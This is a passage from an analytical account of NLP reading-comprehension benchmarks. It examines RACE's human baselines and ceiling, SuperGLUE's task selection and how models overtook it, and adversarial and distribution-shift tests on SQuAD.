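Lai and colleagues collected 137,918 passages and 519,878 questions from three free Chinese websites that carry English exams written by teachers. They then removed everything that a program could not treat as a plain-text question with four options:

- questions with more or fewer than four options;
- passages and questions with images or tables;
- questions containing the words "underlined" or "paragraph", because the text files don't reliably preserve underlining or paragraph breaks;
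- duplicate passages;
- answers that two text-recognition programs read differently (one website stored its answer letters as images).

This left 27,933 passages and 97,687 questions, about a fifth of the original collection. *EMBRACE* (2023), a study of RACE's quality, cites an earlier finding that the cleaning missed some duplicates and some questions about underlined words.

RACE has a middle-school part, for pupils aged 12 to 15, and a high-school part, for those aged 15 to 18. Passages average 202 words in the first and 317 in the second. High-school questions make up 71% of the test set, so they largely determine a model's overall score.

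To find out how much reasoning the questions need, Lai and colleagues drew 50 five-question passages from each part and had crowdworkers sort the 500 questions into five types.

| What the question needs | Middle school | High school | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words in the passage | 29.4% | 11.3% | 15.8% |
| Recognizing a paraphrase of one sentence | 14.8% | 20.6% | 19.2% |
| Reasoning from one sentence | 31.3% | 34.1% | 33.4% |
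| Reasoning from several sentences | 22.6% | 26.9% | 25.8% |
| Cannot be settled from the passage | 1.8% | 7.1% | 5.8% |

The two reasoning rows add up to the 59.2% that Lai and colleagues report. The reasoning questions range from calculating how many hours a park is open if it opens at 8 am and closes at 5 pm to choosing the best title or identifying the writer's attitude. The shares are rough, since the workers who sorted the questions answered about 23% of them incorrectly.

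### Two workers per question, and a ceiling worked out by hand

The lower human figure comes from the same exercise. Two Amazon Mechanical Turk workers answered each of the 500 questions and labeled its type. Lai and colleagues admitted only "master" workers, a status Amazon gives to people with a good record. They paid $0.70 for a middle-school passage and $1.00 for a high-school one, each with five questions to answer and label. They don't mention a majority vote, so the result is presumably an average over individual answers. That makes it more like the SQuAD 1.1 baseline than the group scores for SQuAD 2.0 and GLUE.

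The workers scored 85.1% on middle-school questions and 69.4% on high-school questions. Half the sample came from each part, so a plain average would be about 77%. The published 73.3% is a weighted average in which the high-school score counts three times as much as the middle-school score. Weighting the scores by the test set's actual mix of questions would give 74.0%. A different sample of 500 questions would typically change the result by about two points.

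Lai and colleagues calculated the ceiling from the same 500 questions after setting aside wrong answers and ambiguous questions by hand. It is 95.4% for middle school, 94.2% for high school and 94.5% overall. They describe the filtering in one sentence and give no criteria for ambiguity.

The 94.5% ceiling is best understood as the share of questions that the researchers considered sound. They judged the other 5.5% faulty. Using the ceiling as an estimate of human performance means assuming that a careful reader gets every sound question right and every faulty one wrong. The first assumption makes the estimate too high, while the second makes it too low, since a reader will sometimes pick the expected option on a faulty question.

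Lai and colleagues give no scores for the pupils the exams were meant for. The pupils' scores would have been an obvious human baseline and would have shown how difficult the questions are for them.

### The models between the two figures

The table gives test-set accuracy. The first two BERT ensembles add a component that compares the passage, question and options in more detail, and DCMN+ is a later system of the same kind.

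| System | Type | All | Middle school | High school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Attentive Reader (2017) | Single | 43.3 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| GPT (2018) | Single | 59.0 | 62.9 | 57.4 |
| BERT-large | Single | 72.0 | 76.6 | 70.1 |
| **Crowdworkers** | | **73.3** | **85.1** | **69.4** |
| BERT + OCN | Ensemble | 73.5 | 78.4 | 71.5 |
| BERT + DCMN | Ensemble | 74.1 | 79.5 | 71.8 |
| XLNet (June 2019) | Single | 81.8 | 85.5 | 80.2 |
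| RoBERTa (July 2019) | Single | 83.2 | 86.5 | 81.3 |
| DCMN+ | Ensemble | 84.1 | 88.5 | 82.3 |
| XLNet, retrained | Single | 85.4 | | |
| ALBERT (September 2019) | Single | 86.5 | 89.0 | 85.5 |
| ALBERT (September 2019) | Ensemble | 89.4 | 91.2 | 88.6 |
| **Ceiling** | | **94.5** | **95.4** | **94.2** |

Devlin and colleagues didn't report a RACE score for BERT. The 72.0 that Yang and colleagues used for comparison comes from another research group. (RoBERTa's two partial scores combine to 82.8, not 83.2, so one of its three published numbers is probably slightly off.)

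BERT scored 1.3 points below the crowdworkers overall. It was 0.7 points ahead on the high-school questions but 8.5 points behind on the middle-school ones. The crowdworkers' accuracy dropped by almost 16 points from the middle-school questions to the high-school ones, while BERT's dropped by 6.5 and the single ALBERT model's by 3.5. A tired person paid 20 cents a question may skim a long passage. Fatigue doesn't affect a model, although passages over its input limit are cut short.

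The two BERT ensembles, OCN and DCMN, were the first systems in the table to pass 73.3, by 0.2 and 0.8 points. These leads are too small to be meaningful. If the human score were based on the same mix of questions as the models' scores, OCN would be half a point behind the crowdworkers and DCMN would be level with them. XLNet passed the crowdworkers by 8.5 points as a single model, a lead too large for the mix of questions to explain. Plain BERT could probably have passed them too with more training, since a BERT-large that Lan and colleagues trained for 34 hours scored 77.3 on the development set.

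In September 2019, ALBERT's ensemble scored 89.4 on RACE, about 16 points above the crowdworkers and five below the ceiling, so it could correctly have been reported as either beating people or trailing them. Lan and colleagues instead compared it with the best system when RACE came out, which scored 44.1, and attributed the gain mainly to pre-training.

### The last points below the ceiling

Megatron-BERT, a version of BERT with 3.9 billion parameters, raised the best ensemble score to 90.9. In November 2020, Jiang, Wu and colleagues reported scores of 90.7 for a single model and 91.4 for an ensemble, both built on ALBERT, in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension with Single-choice Decision and Transfer Learning*.

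Earlier systems were trained to score a question's correct option above the other three. Jiang and colleagues at Tencent instead trained ALBERT to judge each option separately as correct or incorrect. At test time, the system still picks the option with the highest score. This change added 0.8 points. It also allowed them to train on datasets without four options, such as SQuAD 2.0, where a question and its reference answer serve as one correct example. Training on such datasets added another 0.4 points, and automatic tuning of the training settings brought the single model to 90.0.

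The last 0.7 points came from 446,095 additional training examples that Jiang and colleagues gathered from websites, more than RACE provided. They don't name the sites or describe a check for overlap with the RACE test set. Lai and colleagues had also taken their questions from public websites, so some test questions could have been among the new training examples, and the size of the gain doesn't show whether they were.

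Papers With Code 2's *Reading Comprehension on RACE*, an archived table of published results, lists the 91.4 ensemble first and Megatron-BERT second at 90.9. The ensemble is 3.1 points below 94.5, a gap that matters only if 94.5 is the right ceiling. *Transfer Learning Enhanced Single-choice Decision for Multi-choice Question Answering* (2024) still presents 90.7 as the best single-model result.

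### A second set of questions for comparison

Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020), in *STARC*, examined RACE's questions by giving people and models the same tasks on RACE and on a new test, OneStopQA. OneStopQA uses 30 articles from *The Guardian* that a publisher of English lessons had already rewritten at two easier levels. They wrote three questions for each of the 162 paragraphs, each designed to work with all three versions of the paragraph.

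STARC is the name of their scheme for writing the options. One paragraph is about Bolivia's exemption from a 1961 drugs convention, which allows its indigenous people to chew coca leaves. The question asks what the purpose of the convention was, and the options amount to the following:

- A. To set common rules on drugs for many countries
- B. To debate whether Bolivia's tribes may chew coca
- C. To debate whether Bolivia's constitution is legally valid
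- D. To arrange for countries to hand over drug traffickers

Option A is correct, B is a misunderstanding of the words that contain the answer, C is based on another part of the paragraph, and D sounds plausible but has no support in the text. These letters only label each option's role, so the order readers saw didn't give away the answer. Berzak and colleagues tested draft questions on 96 people per article and marked a question for revision if, for example, more than 60% guessed the answer before reading the paragraph or fewer than half got it right afterwards.

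For the main experiments, Berzak and colleagues used 324 OneStopQA questions, each paired with both the original and the simplest version of its paragraph, and 648 questions from the RACE test set, half from each school level. Participants on the crowdsourcing platform Prolific did one of three tasks: answer the question, guess the answer without the passage, or judge whether the question had exactly one correct answer. Three people did each task for each pairing of question and passage. The researchers excluded anyone who failed either of two simple practice items and paid a bonus for each correct answer in the first two tasks. Twelve university students also worked through 432 of these pairings in a laboratory.

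| | RACE | OneStopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| RoBERTa | 82.9 | 86.0 |
| Students in the laboratory | 84.7 | 95.3 |
| Crowdworkers, without the passage | 39.5 | 32.1 |
| RoBERTa, without the passage | 47.1 | 37.2 |
| RoBERTa, with only the four options | 40.0 | 34.7 |
| Questions that all three judges rejected | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Estimated ceiling | 88.8 | 97.9 |

The 74.3 is close to the 73.3 that Lai and colleagues found three years earlier, despite the practice items and bonuses. Crowdworkers' performance on RACE therefore seems stable, but it is a low estimate of what people can do. The students scored about ten points higher, although each answered only 18 RACE questions, which makes their average uncertain by two or three points.

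### Answering without the passage

For the guessing test, Berzak and colleagues trained and tested RoBERTa on RACE with the passages removed. It got 47.1% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. Some of those correct answers were luck. A system that answered just under 30% of the questions reliably and guessed the rest at random would get the same score.

Readers can answer some questions from general knowledge alone. One question about the passage on Alice Brown's letter is where the first postage stamp was made. The options are "in England", "in America", "by Alice" and "in 1910", and a reader who has heard of the Penny Black can answer without reading the passage. *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (2022) attributes part of the problem to wrong options like these, which a reader can rule out without the text.

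World knowledge about the question can't be the whole explanation, since RoBERTa still scored 40.0 without the passage or the question. It must have used regularities in how exam writers phrase right and wrong answers, because it saw only the four options. Berzak and colleagues suggest that people find such regularities hard to spot, and their overlap figures support this. People and RoBERTa both guessed correctly on 18% of the RACE questions, almost exactly the share expected if their successes were independent (0.471 × 0.395 = 0.186). The 12% overlap on OneStopQA also fits independence.

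OneStopQA's guessing scores are lower partly because Berzak and colleagues revised the questions that people guessed too easily. RoBERTa also had far fewer questions from which to learn OneStopQA's patterns. It still scored well above chance there, and other carefully made exams have the same weakness. *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (2023) compares RACE++, an extended version of RACE, with exam questions from Cambridge. Without the passage, a later model scored 59.4% on RACE++ and between 48.6% and 51.4% on the four Cambridge levels. On one of the advanced levels it scored only 56.9% with the passage, so the passage added less than six points.

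A question can be sound even if its answer is guessable, and a model that can guess the answer might also be able to find it by reading. The guessing scores therefore show how much of a RACE score a model could earn without reading, but not how much any model did earn that way. They also put the floor for RACE well above the 25% expected from random choice. GPT's 59.0 was only 12 points above what RoBERTa later scored without any passages.

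### What the faulty questions do to the ceiling

In the third task, all three judges agreed on 18.3% of the RACE questions that there was either no correct answer or more than one. This was true of 8.0% of middle school questions and 22.5% of high school questions. Lai and colleagues' ceiling of 94.5 implies that only 5.5% of questions have such a flaw.

The judges may have rejected some questions because they missed the relevant sentence, which is easier to do in RACE's long passages than in OneStopQA's short paragraphs. But they rejected only 3.4% of the OneStopQA questions under the same instructions, so they weren't generally quick to find fault. A question also counted as rejected only if all three judges rejected it. The difference from 5.5% is too large to come from sampling alone.

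If 18.3% of the questions are faulty, a perfect reader can be sure of only the other 81.7%. The overall score then depends on how often that reader happens to choose the expected option on the faulty ones. Berzak and colleagues gave each faulty question a credit of one divided by the average number of options that the judges considered correct, and counted "no correct answer" as four. A question with two defensible options thus earns half a point. The average credit works out at about 39%, which gives their ceiling of 88.8. Other assumptions give other ceilings:

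| How a perfect reader does on the faulty questions | Matches the answer key | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses among all four options | 25% | 86.3 |
| Gets the credit that Berzak and colleagues assigned | 39% | 88.8 |
| Guesses as well as RoBERTa did without passages | 47% | 90.3 |
| Always narrows the choice to two and guesses | 50% | 90.9 |
| Does what a ceiling of 94.5 requires | 70% | 94.5 |

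To reach 94.5, a reader would have to match the answer key on 70% of the questions that three judges had unanimously rejected. That is possible, because one of two defensible options is often a little better than the other, but careful reading alone would guarantee much less. A ceiling of around 90 fits the evidence better. The students' 84.7 is also nearer to 88.8 than to 94.5, and the same students scored 95.3 on OneStopQA, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of their RACE errors. RACE's longer passages may account for some of them.

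If the ceiling is 88.8 rather than 94.5, ALBERT's ensemble had already passed it by 0.6 points in September 2019. On the high-school questions, where Berzak and colleagues put the ceiling at 86.4, the ensemble scored 2.2 points above it. On the middle-school questions, it scored 3.5 points below the ceiling of 94.7.

A model can score above such a ceiling by predicting which answers the exam writers marked as correct. Jiang and colleagues' ensemble, at 91.4, must have matched the answer key on at least 53% of the faulty questions if 18.3% of the whole test is faulty. A model fine-tuned on almost 88,000 questions from the same kind of exam has many chances to learn which of two defensible answers a teacher tends to prefer. Berzak and colleagues concluded that models probably had little meaningful improvement left to make on RACE.

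Other researchers have repaired faulty questions. For *PALRACE* (2021), a dataset for studying how people read, two graduate students proofread a selection of RACE's high-school passages. They checked that every answer was correct and that readers could not easily guess it without the passage.

### How far behind the students RoBERTa was

How RoBERTa compares with people depends on the questions and on who answers them. It beat the crowdworkers on both RACE and OneStopQA. It trailed the students by only 1.8 points on RACE, well within the uncertainty of their score, but by 9.3 points on OneStopQA. RACE's faulty questions lowered the students' score and so hid most of the gap.

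RoBERTa's score was nearly the same on RACE and OneStopQA. Even when trained only on RACE, it scored 85.6 on OneStopQA, so what it learned from Chinese school exams carried over to newspaper articles. An older model, the Stanford Attentive Reader, fell from 42.8 on RACE to 34.3 on OneStopQA, even with extra training on OneStopQA questions.

Each OneStopQA option has a fixed role, so the errors can also be compared. RoBERTa chose B, which misinterprets the relevant words, on 8.9% of the questions, C on 3.0% and D on 2.1%. The crowdworkers chose B on 10.3%, C on 6.8% and D on 2.2%. Berzak and colleagues take the shared order as a sign of deeper parallels between human and machine reading, but it is weak evidence because they wrote B to be the most tempting wrong answer and D the least.

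## SuperGLUE: a harder successor and how long it lasted

After models passed the crowdworkers' score on GLUE, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues built SuperGLUE to restore headroom, the gap between the best model's score and the human baseline or the maximum score. They expected real progress on the new tasks to require substantive innovations, such as ways of learning from fewer examples.

SuperGLUE launched on 14 August 2019 with a human average of 89.8 and a BERT baseline of 69.0. Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human average on 29 December 2020, a little over 16 months later.

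### Choosing tasks that people could do and BERT could not

Wang and colleagues publicly called for tasks and received about 30 proposals. They wanted tasks with public training data, an automatic score that agrees with human judgement, and a format simple enough that teams wouldn't build special-purpose models for it. The tasks also had to be too hard for systems of the time but manageable for most college-educated people.

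To check difficulty, SuperGLUE tested BERT and a group of crowdworkers on the candidate tasks that met its other criteria. It dropped tasks that people couldn't do well without long training and tasks on which BERT scored too close to people.

| Rejected task | BERT | People | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences with reordered words mean the same? (PAWS) | 91.9 | 84 | Accuracy |
| Is a question on Quora insincere? | 67.2 | 66.7 | F1 |
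| How distressed is the writer of a message? | 0.55 | 0.35 | Correlation |
| Which person does a pronoun refer to? (GAP) | 91.0 | 94.9 | F1 |
| Does a category fit a word or phrase? | 55.0 | 60.2 | F1 |
| Is a search query well formed? | 82.3 | 88.4 | Accuracy |

BERT beat people on the first three tasks, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the human scores depended on how clear the instructions were and how hard the workers tried. A rule that keeps only tasks where people score well above BERT would therefore also exclude a task like GLUE's QQP, where people score low because they have to guess the labelling criteria. Any benchmark chosen in this way will start with a wide gap between people and BERT.

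Eight tasks remained. RTE and the Winograd pronoun task came from GLUE, where they had been the hardest.

| Task | What the system has to decide | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Is the answer to a Google user's question yes or no, given a Wikipedia passage? | 9,427 |
| CB | Does a text commit its author to a claim, to its opposite, or to neither? | 250 |
| COPA | Which of two sentences is the likelier cause or effect of a third? | 400 |
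| MultiRC | Which of the listed answers to a question about a paragraph are correct? | 5,100 |
| ReCoRD | Which name from a news article fills the gap in a sentence about it? | 101,000 |
| RTE | Does one text follow from another, yes or no? | 2,500 |
| WiC | Does a word have the same sense in two sentences? | 6,000 |
| WSC | Does a marked pronoun refer to a marked noun? | 554 |

One COPA item asks whether the cause of "My body cast a shadow over the grass" was that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut. A WiC item asks whether "board" has the same meaning in "Room and board" and "He nailed boards across the windows", and the answer is no. Three of the tasks have fewer than 600 training examples, in line with Nangia and Bowman's advice to focus on learning from small training sets.

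### Four new human scores and four old ones

Wang and colleagues collected human scores for BoolQ, CB, COPA and WSC. Workers on Mechanical Turk practised on up to 30 development examples and checked their answers as they went. Only those who completed at least five examples and scored at or above the median could continue, a stricter filter than the 65% threshold for GLUE. Pay averaged $23.75 an hour.

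The other four scores came from Nangia and Bowman's GLUE study and the papers that introduced MultiRC, *WiC* (Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018) and *ReCoRD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2018).

| Task | Human score | Test items | Answers per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 100 | 5, majority vote |
| CB (F1 / accuracy) | 95.8 / 98.9 | 100 | 5, majority vote |
| COPA | 100 | 100 | 5, majority vote |
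| WSC | 100 | All 146 | 5, majority vote |
| RTE | 93.6 | 500 | 5, majority vote |
| WiC | 80.0 | 350 | 1 (2 for 50 of the items) |
| ReCoRD (F1 / EM) | 91.7 / 91.3 | All, about 10,000 | 1 |
| MultiRC (F1 / EM) | 81.8 / 51.9 | An earlier, smaller test set | Not stated in the SuperGLUE paper |

The human average of 89.8 therefore mixes group votes with individual answers. It also depends on which questions were sampled. On BoolQ, a different sample of 100 questions would typically move the score by about three points. By a rough calculation, resampling all the tasks would move the average by about half a point.

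Some of the scores are high partly because of how the researchers set up the task. For CB, they used only texts on which the original annotators had largely agreed, which removed most of the items that people would get wrong. The WSC questions are probably the same as those in GLUE's WNLI, since both test sets have 146 items and the same share of each label. Nangia and Bowman's workers scored 95.9 on them, while the SuperGLUE workers, who had a simpler question format and a stricter entry test, scored 100.

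### A launch gap of 18 points

Wang and colleagues also tested BERT++, a version of BERT that trained on related datasets before training on four of the tasks. It averaged 71.5, 18.3 points below the human average. For tasks with two metrics, the table shows their average. The last two columns come from the leaderboard of 6 January 2021.

| Task | People | BERT++ | RoBERTa | T5 | DeBERTa, ensemble |
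|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 79.0 | 87.1 | 91.2 | 90.4 |
| CB | 97.4 | 87.6 | 92.9 | 95.4 | 96.7 |
| COPA | 100 | 73.8 | 90.6 | 94.8 | 98.4 |
| MultiRC | 66.9 | 47.1 | 68.5 | 75.7 | 76.0 |
| ReCoRD | 91.5 | 71.7 | 90.3 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 79.0 | 88.2 | 92.5 | 93.2 |
| WiC | 80.0 | 69.5 | 69.9 | 76.9 | 77.5 |
| WSC | 100 | 64.3 | 89.0 | 93.8 | 95.9 |
| **Average** | **89.8** | **71.5** | **84.6** | **89.3** | **90.3** |

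The gap was widest on WSC, where BERT scored slightly lower than a program that always gives the more common answer.

But BERT was no longer the best system available. The SuperGLUE paper cites results from other researchers of 84.4 on COPA, 86.3 on RTE and 90.4 on WNLI. If the best results it cites replace the BERT++ scores, and the WNLI result carries over to WSC, the average rises to about 77.5 and the gap shrinks to about 12 points. On that estimate, a third of the launch gap came from using BERT as the baseline.

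### RoBERTa, T5 and DeBERTa

The launch announcement, Facebook AI's *New advances in natural language processing to better connect people* (2019), already reported that RoBERTa had passed the human score on MultiRC. RoBERTa averaged 84.6 overall, closing 13.1 points of the 18.3-point gap to the human baseline.

Google's T5 reached 88.9 on SuperGLUE in October 2019. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) describes how the model handles every task by reading text and writing text. For a pronoun question, it writes the noun the pronoun refers to. In pre-training, T5 learned to fill in missing runs of words in a cleaned-up collection of web pages, processing more than a trillion word pieces.

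They trained T5 in five sizes, and the SuperGLUE average rose with each one:

- 60 million parameters: 63.3
- 220 million: 76.2
- 770 million: 82.3
- 3 billion: 86.4
- 11 billion: 88.9

The 220-million-parameter version is smaller than BERT-large but still beat BERT++ by almost five points, so size was not the only reason for the gains. In a separate comparison at that size, about 30 times as much pre-training raised the development-set average from 71.4 to 73.9, and the team's other training changes raised it to 75.6.

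After T5, models were 0.9 points short of the human average, and closing that distance took 14 months. He, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *DeBERTa*, changed how self-attention handles word order. BERT adds a word's position to its vector at the start, while DeBERTa keeps a content vector H and a relative-position vector P apart. Leaving out the learned weights, the attention score between word pieces i and j is

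A(i, j) = Hᵢ · Hⱼ + Hᵢ · P(j|i) + P(i|j) · Hⱼ

The first term compares the contents of the two pieces, and the other two relate each piece's content to the distance between them. "Deep" and "learning", for example, should affect each other more when they are adjacent. The network doesn't add absolute positions until just before it predicts the masked words.

At base size, DeBERTa scored 71.7 on RACE and 82.5 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 66.8 and 79.5 for a RoBERTa that the same team trained on the same text. For SuperGLUE, the team built a version with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, which scored 89.9 as a single model on 29 December 2020.

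The single model's unrounded lead over the human average was about 0.09 points, roughly the value of one WSC question. By 6 January 2021, a DeBERTa ensemble had scored 90.3 and T5 + Meena, a Google entry, had scored 90.2. Both led the human average by about half a point, which is no larger than the sampling error in that average.

The average rose slowly after that. *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (2022) describes Vega v2, which led the leaderboard in October 2022 with 91.3, one point more than DeBERTa had scored 21 months earlier.

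### Five tasks on which people still led

In January 2021, people outscored the DeBERTa ensemble on five of the eight tasks: WSC by 4.1 points, WiC by 2.5, COPA by 1.6, CB by 0.7 and RTE by 0.4. The ensemble scored higher on BoolQ, ReCoRD and MultiRC.

The DeBERTa ensemble's overall lead over people depended on MultiRC, where it was 9.1 points ahead. Without that task, people would have averaged 93.1 and DeBERTa 92.3. Raffel and colleagues had already noticed that T5 beat people by a wide margin on MultiRC and ReCoRD, and suspected that the metrics favour machine answers.

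Exact match on MultiRC is harsh because one wrong judgement about any listed answer makes the whole question count as wrong. If each question lists five answers and a person judges each answer correctly 88% of the time, with independent errors, they get only 53% of the questions right. The human exact-match score was 51.9.

The human leads on CB, RTE and COPA are also weak evidence that people outperform DeBERTa. On COPA, a group whose true accuracy equalled DeBERTa's 98.4% would answer all 100 sampled questions correctly about one time in five. The clearest human lead is on WSC, where the workers answered every question in the test set correctly and DeBERTa missed six.

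He and colleagues called the result "an important milestone toward general AI", but they also wrote that DeBERTa "is by no means reaching the human-level intelligence of NLU" (natural language understanding). They reasoned that people can combine what they know to do a new task with little or no demonstration, while DeBERTa had trained on each task's labelled examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 had been tested under conditions closer to this, with 32 examples per task and no fine-tuning. According to *Deep Transfer Learning & Beyond* (2021), it scored 71.8, about level with BERT++.

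Sam Bowman, one of SuperGLUE's creators, told VentureBeat there was no reason to expect the benchmark to detect further progress "beyond a small remaining margin" (*AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*). He also said no successor was coming soon.

### Lasting difficulty, or difficulty for BERT?

Most of SuperGLUE's difficulty was specific to BERT as Google had trained it. RoBERTa, essentially BERT trained longer on more text, closed 72% of the launch gap to the human baseline. Wang and colleagues had hoped that progress on SuperGLUE would require more innovation than longer training.

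The size of BERT's deficit was also a poor predictor of how long a task would remain difficult for models. BERT++ scored 35.7 points below humans on WSC and 26.2 below on COPA, and RoBERTa closed about two thirds of each gap. On WiC, BERT++ was only 10.5 points behind, but RoBERTa improved on its score by just 0.4 points.

On WSC, part of the deficit came from how the baseline posed the question. The baseline used a newly added classifier to judge one noun at a time. RoBERTa's entry masked the pronoun and chose among the nouns in the sentence, much as Kocijan and colleagues had done for WNLI. *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) compared these two formats and four intermediate ones, with 60 training runs for each. Switching from the baseline's format to RoBERTa's raised accuracy on the 104 development questions by 21.1 points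 for RoBERTa and 10.5 for BERT.

The effect was smaller on the test set, where Liu, Huang and colleagues combined the best five runs for each format. RoBERTa scored 80 in the baseline's format and 86 in its own. Since the BERT baseline had scored only 64, the better model and more careful tuning probably raised the best achievable score more than the format did. The format mainly affected how reliably a team could reach that score. The researchers recommended that benchmark creators supply the candidate nouns, so that teams couldn't gain points by extracting them.

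In defence of the selection rule, SuperGLUE did separate the models of 2019 and 2020 well, with the smallest and largest T5 scoring 26 points apart. Wang and colleagues also had to choose from existing datasets with public training data. Bowman described the ones they chose as among the hardest freely available at the time.

Better training took longest to raise scores on WiC, possibly in part because of its labels. They come from dictionaries such as WordNet, so a pair counts as "same sense" if the dictionary lists both uses under one sense. The human annotators had no dictionary, and two annotators judging the same items agreed on only 80% of them. *WiC = TSV = WSD* (2021) reports that a program can solve 76.1% of the test items by finding the example sentences in WordNet for about half of them and guessing the rest. Wang and colleagues ban SuperGLUE entries from using this source. DeBERTa's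 score of 77.5 is only slightly higher than that program's.

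## What happened when the test was changed

The test questions in these benchmarks closely resemble the training questions, because the same kind of people wrote both about the same kind of text. A model can therefore gain points by using a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in one dataset but doesn't require the ability the test is meant to measure. From 2017 on, researchers looked for shortcuts by keeping the task and changing the text. Models usually lost far more points than people did. Many researchers concluded that the models did not understand language, but the experiments can't support a claim that broad.

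### One extra sentence

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) added a sentence to the end of SQuAD paragraphs. According to one paragraph, John Elway was 38 when he led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII. An ensemble version of BiDAF, a well-known model of the time, correctly answered "John Elway" when asked which quarterback was 38 in that game. After Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model answered "Jeff Dean".

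The extra sentence doesn't contradict the right answer. A program wrote such sentences by altering the question, and crowdworkers cleaned them up. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it worked like this:

1. The program replaced names and numbers with similar ones and other words with their opposites, so "ABC" became "NBC" and "domestic" became "foreign".
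2. It chose a fake answer of the same grammatical type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
3. It combined the two into a statement, "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each corrected the grammar, and three others threw out any version that was still ungrammatical or that conflicted with the right answer.

Jia and Liang ran two versions of the test on 1,000 questions from the development set. AddOneSent adds one of the approved sentences at random. AddSent tries all of them, up to five per question, and counts only the worst answer. The BERT and XLNet scores below are from a comparison in Bowman's *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). All figures are F1.

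| | Original | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority of three) | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |
| Average of 16 models, 2017 | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| ReasoNet ensemble, 2017 | 81.1 | 49.8 | 39.4 |
| BERT-base, 2018 | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| XLNet-base, 2019 | 89 | 77 | 69 |

AddOneSent is the fairer comparison with people. Human readers make occasional mistakes on any paragraph, so taking the worst of five attempts lowers their score even if the extra sentence has no effect. If a group gets a question wrong 7% of the time at random, at least one of five attempts fails about 30% of the time. Fixed models don't have this random error because they give the same answer to the same text every time. On AddOneSent, people lost 3.4 points and the sixteen models lost an average of 29.

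People and models also made different kinds of errors. When the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely switched from a right answer to a wrong one, they took the wrong answer from the extra sentence 96.6% of the time. People did so 27.3% of the time, so most of their new errors were ordinary mistakes.

Of the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still got right, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of the questions on which the extra sentence misled it. The model seems to have depended heavily on finding text that resembled the question. Jia and Liang called this weakness overstability, meaning that a model's answer stays the same when a small change in wording has changed the meaning. Ungrammatical text also misled models. When a program added ten-word strings of gibberish tailored to each model, the average F1 of four models fell to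 6.7.

Jia and Liang then retrained BiDAF on paragraphs with distracting sentences. Its AddSent score rose from 34.8 to 70.4, and its score on ordinary questions barely changed. But when they put the distracting sentence at the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the original model. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

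### SQuAD questions about newspapers, Reddit and product reviews

Jia and Liang designed their sentences to mislead, and few real texts contain anything like them. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) studied a more ordinary change, the use of text from a different source. Researchers call such a difference between training and test data a distribution shift.

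Miller and colleagues repeated SQuAD's procedure with the same task page and instructions, and the same pay adjusted for inflation. They collected between 7,938 and 10,065 questions on each of four sources: Wikipedia articles that SQuAD had not used, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They then ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD 1.1 leaderboard on all four.

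For each extra point that models scored on the old hidden test, they scored another 0.92 points on the new Wikipedia questions, all the way up the ranking. This suggests that models had not become specialised to the old test's 9,533 questions, even though teams had competed on them for years and kept whatever scored well. If they had, later models should have improved much less on the new questions than on the old ones. The public development set showed no such overfitting either, except in three entries that had trained on it directly.

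Miller and colleagues set a human baseline by answering about 1,000 questions from each set themselves. They first practised on 500 training questions, comparing their answers with the stored ones. Their baseline is much stronger than the crowdworkers' score of 91.2, but it comes from a few researchers who knew the dataset well.

| F1 | SQuAD 1.1 | New Wikipedia | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (the researchers) | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
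| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| XLNet-123, a variant | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 |
| BERT-large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 69.2 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

On Wikipedia text, XLNet matched the well-practised researchers. On the other sources, models' scores fell more than people's. The average model scored 3.8 points lower on news than on SQuAD, 14.0 lower on Reddit and 17.4 lower on Amazon, while the researchers scored 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points lower. The change of topic may have lowered people's scores by even less, because they did almost as well on Amazon reviews as on the new Wikipedia questions.

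These averages cover many old models. BERT-large lost only 2.1 points on news, but it lost 11.5 on Reddit and 11.9 on Amazon. In general, a model that scored one point higher on SQuAD scored 1.36 points higher on Amazon, so the gap was closing, but too slowly for SQuAD progress alone to eliminate it. At that rate, BERT-large would need a SQuAD score of 101 to match people on Amazon reviews, and XLNet-123 would need 99.6.

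Models with similar SQuAD scores could also perform very differently on other text. XLNet lost nearly 10 F1 points and 40 exact-match points on news articles, but XLNet-123 did not have this problem. Miller and colleagues couldn't explain this by differences in punctuation characters.

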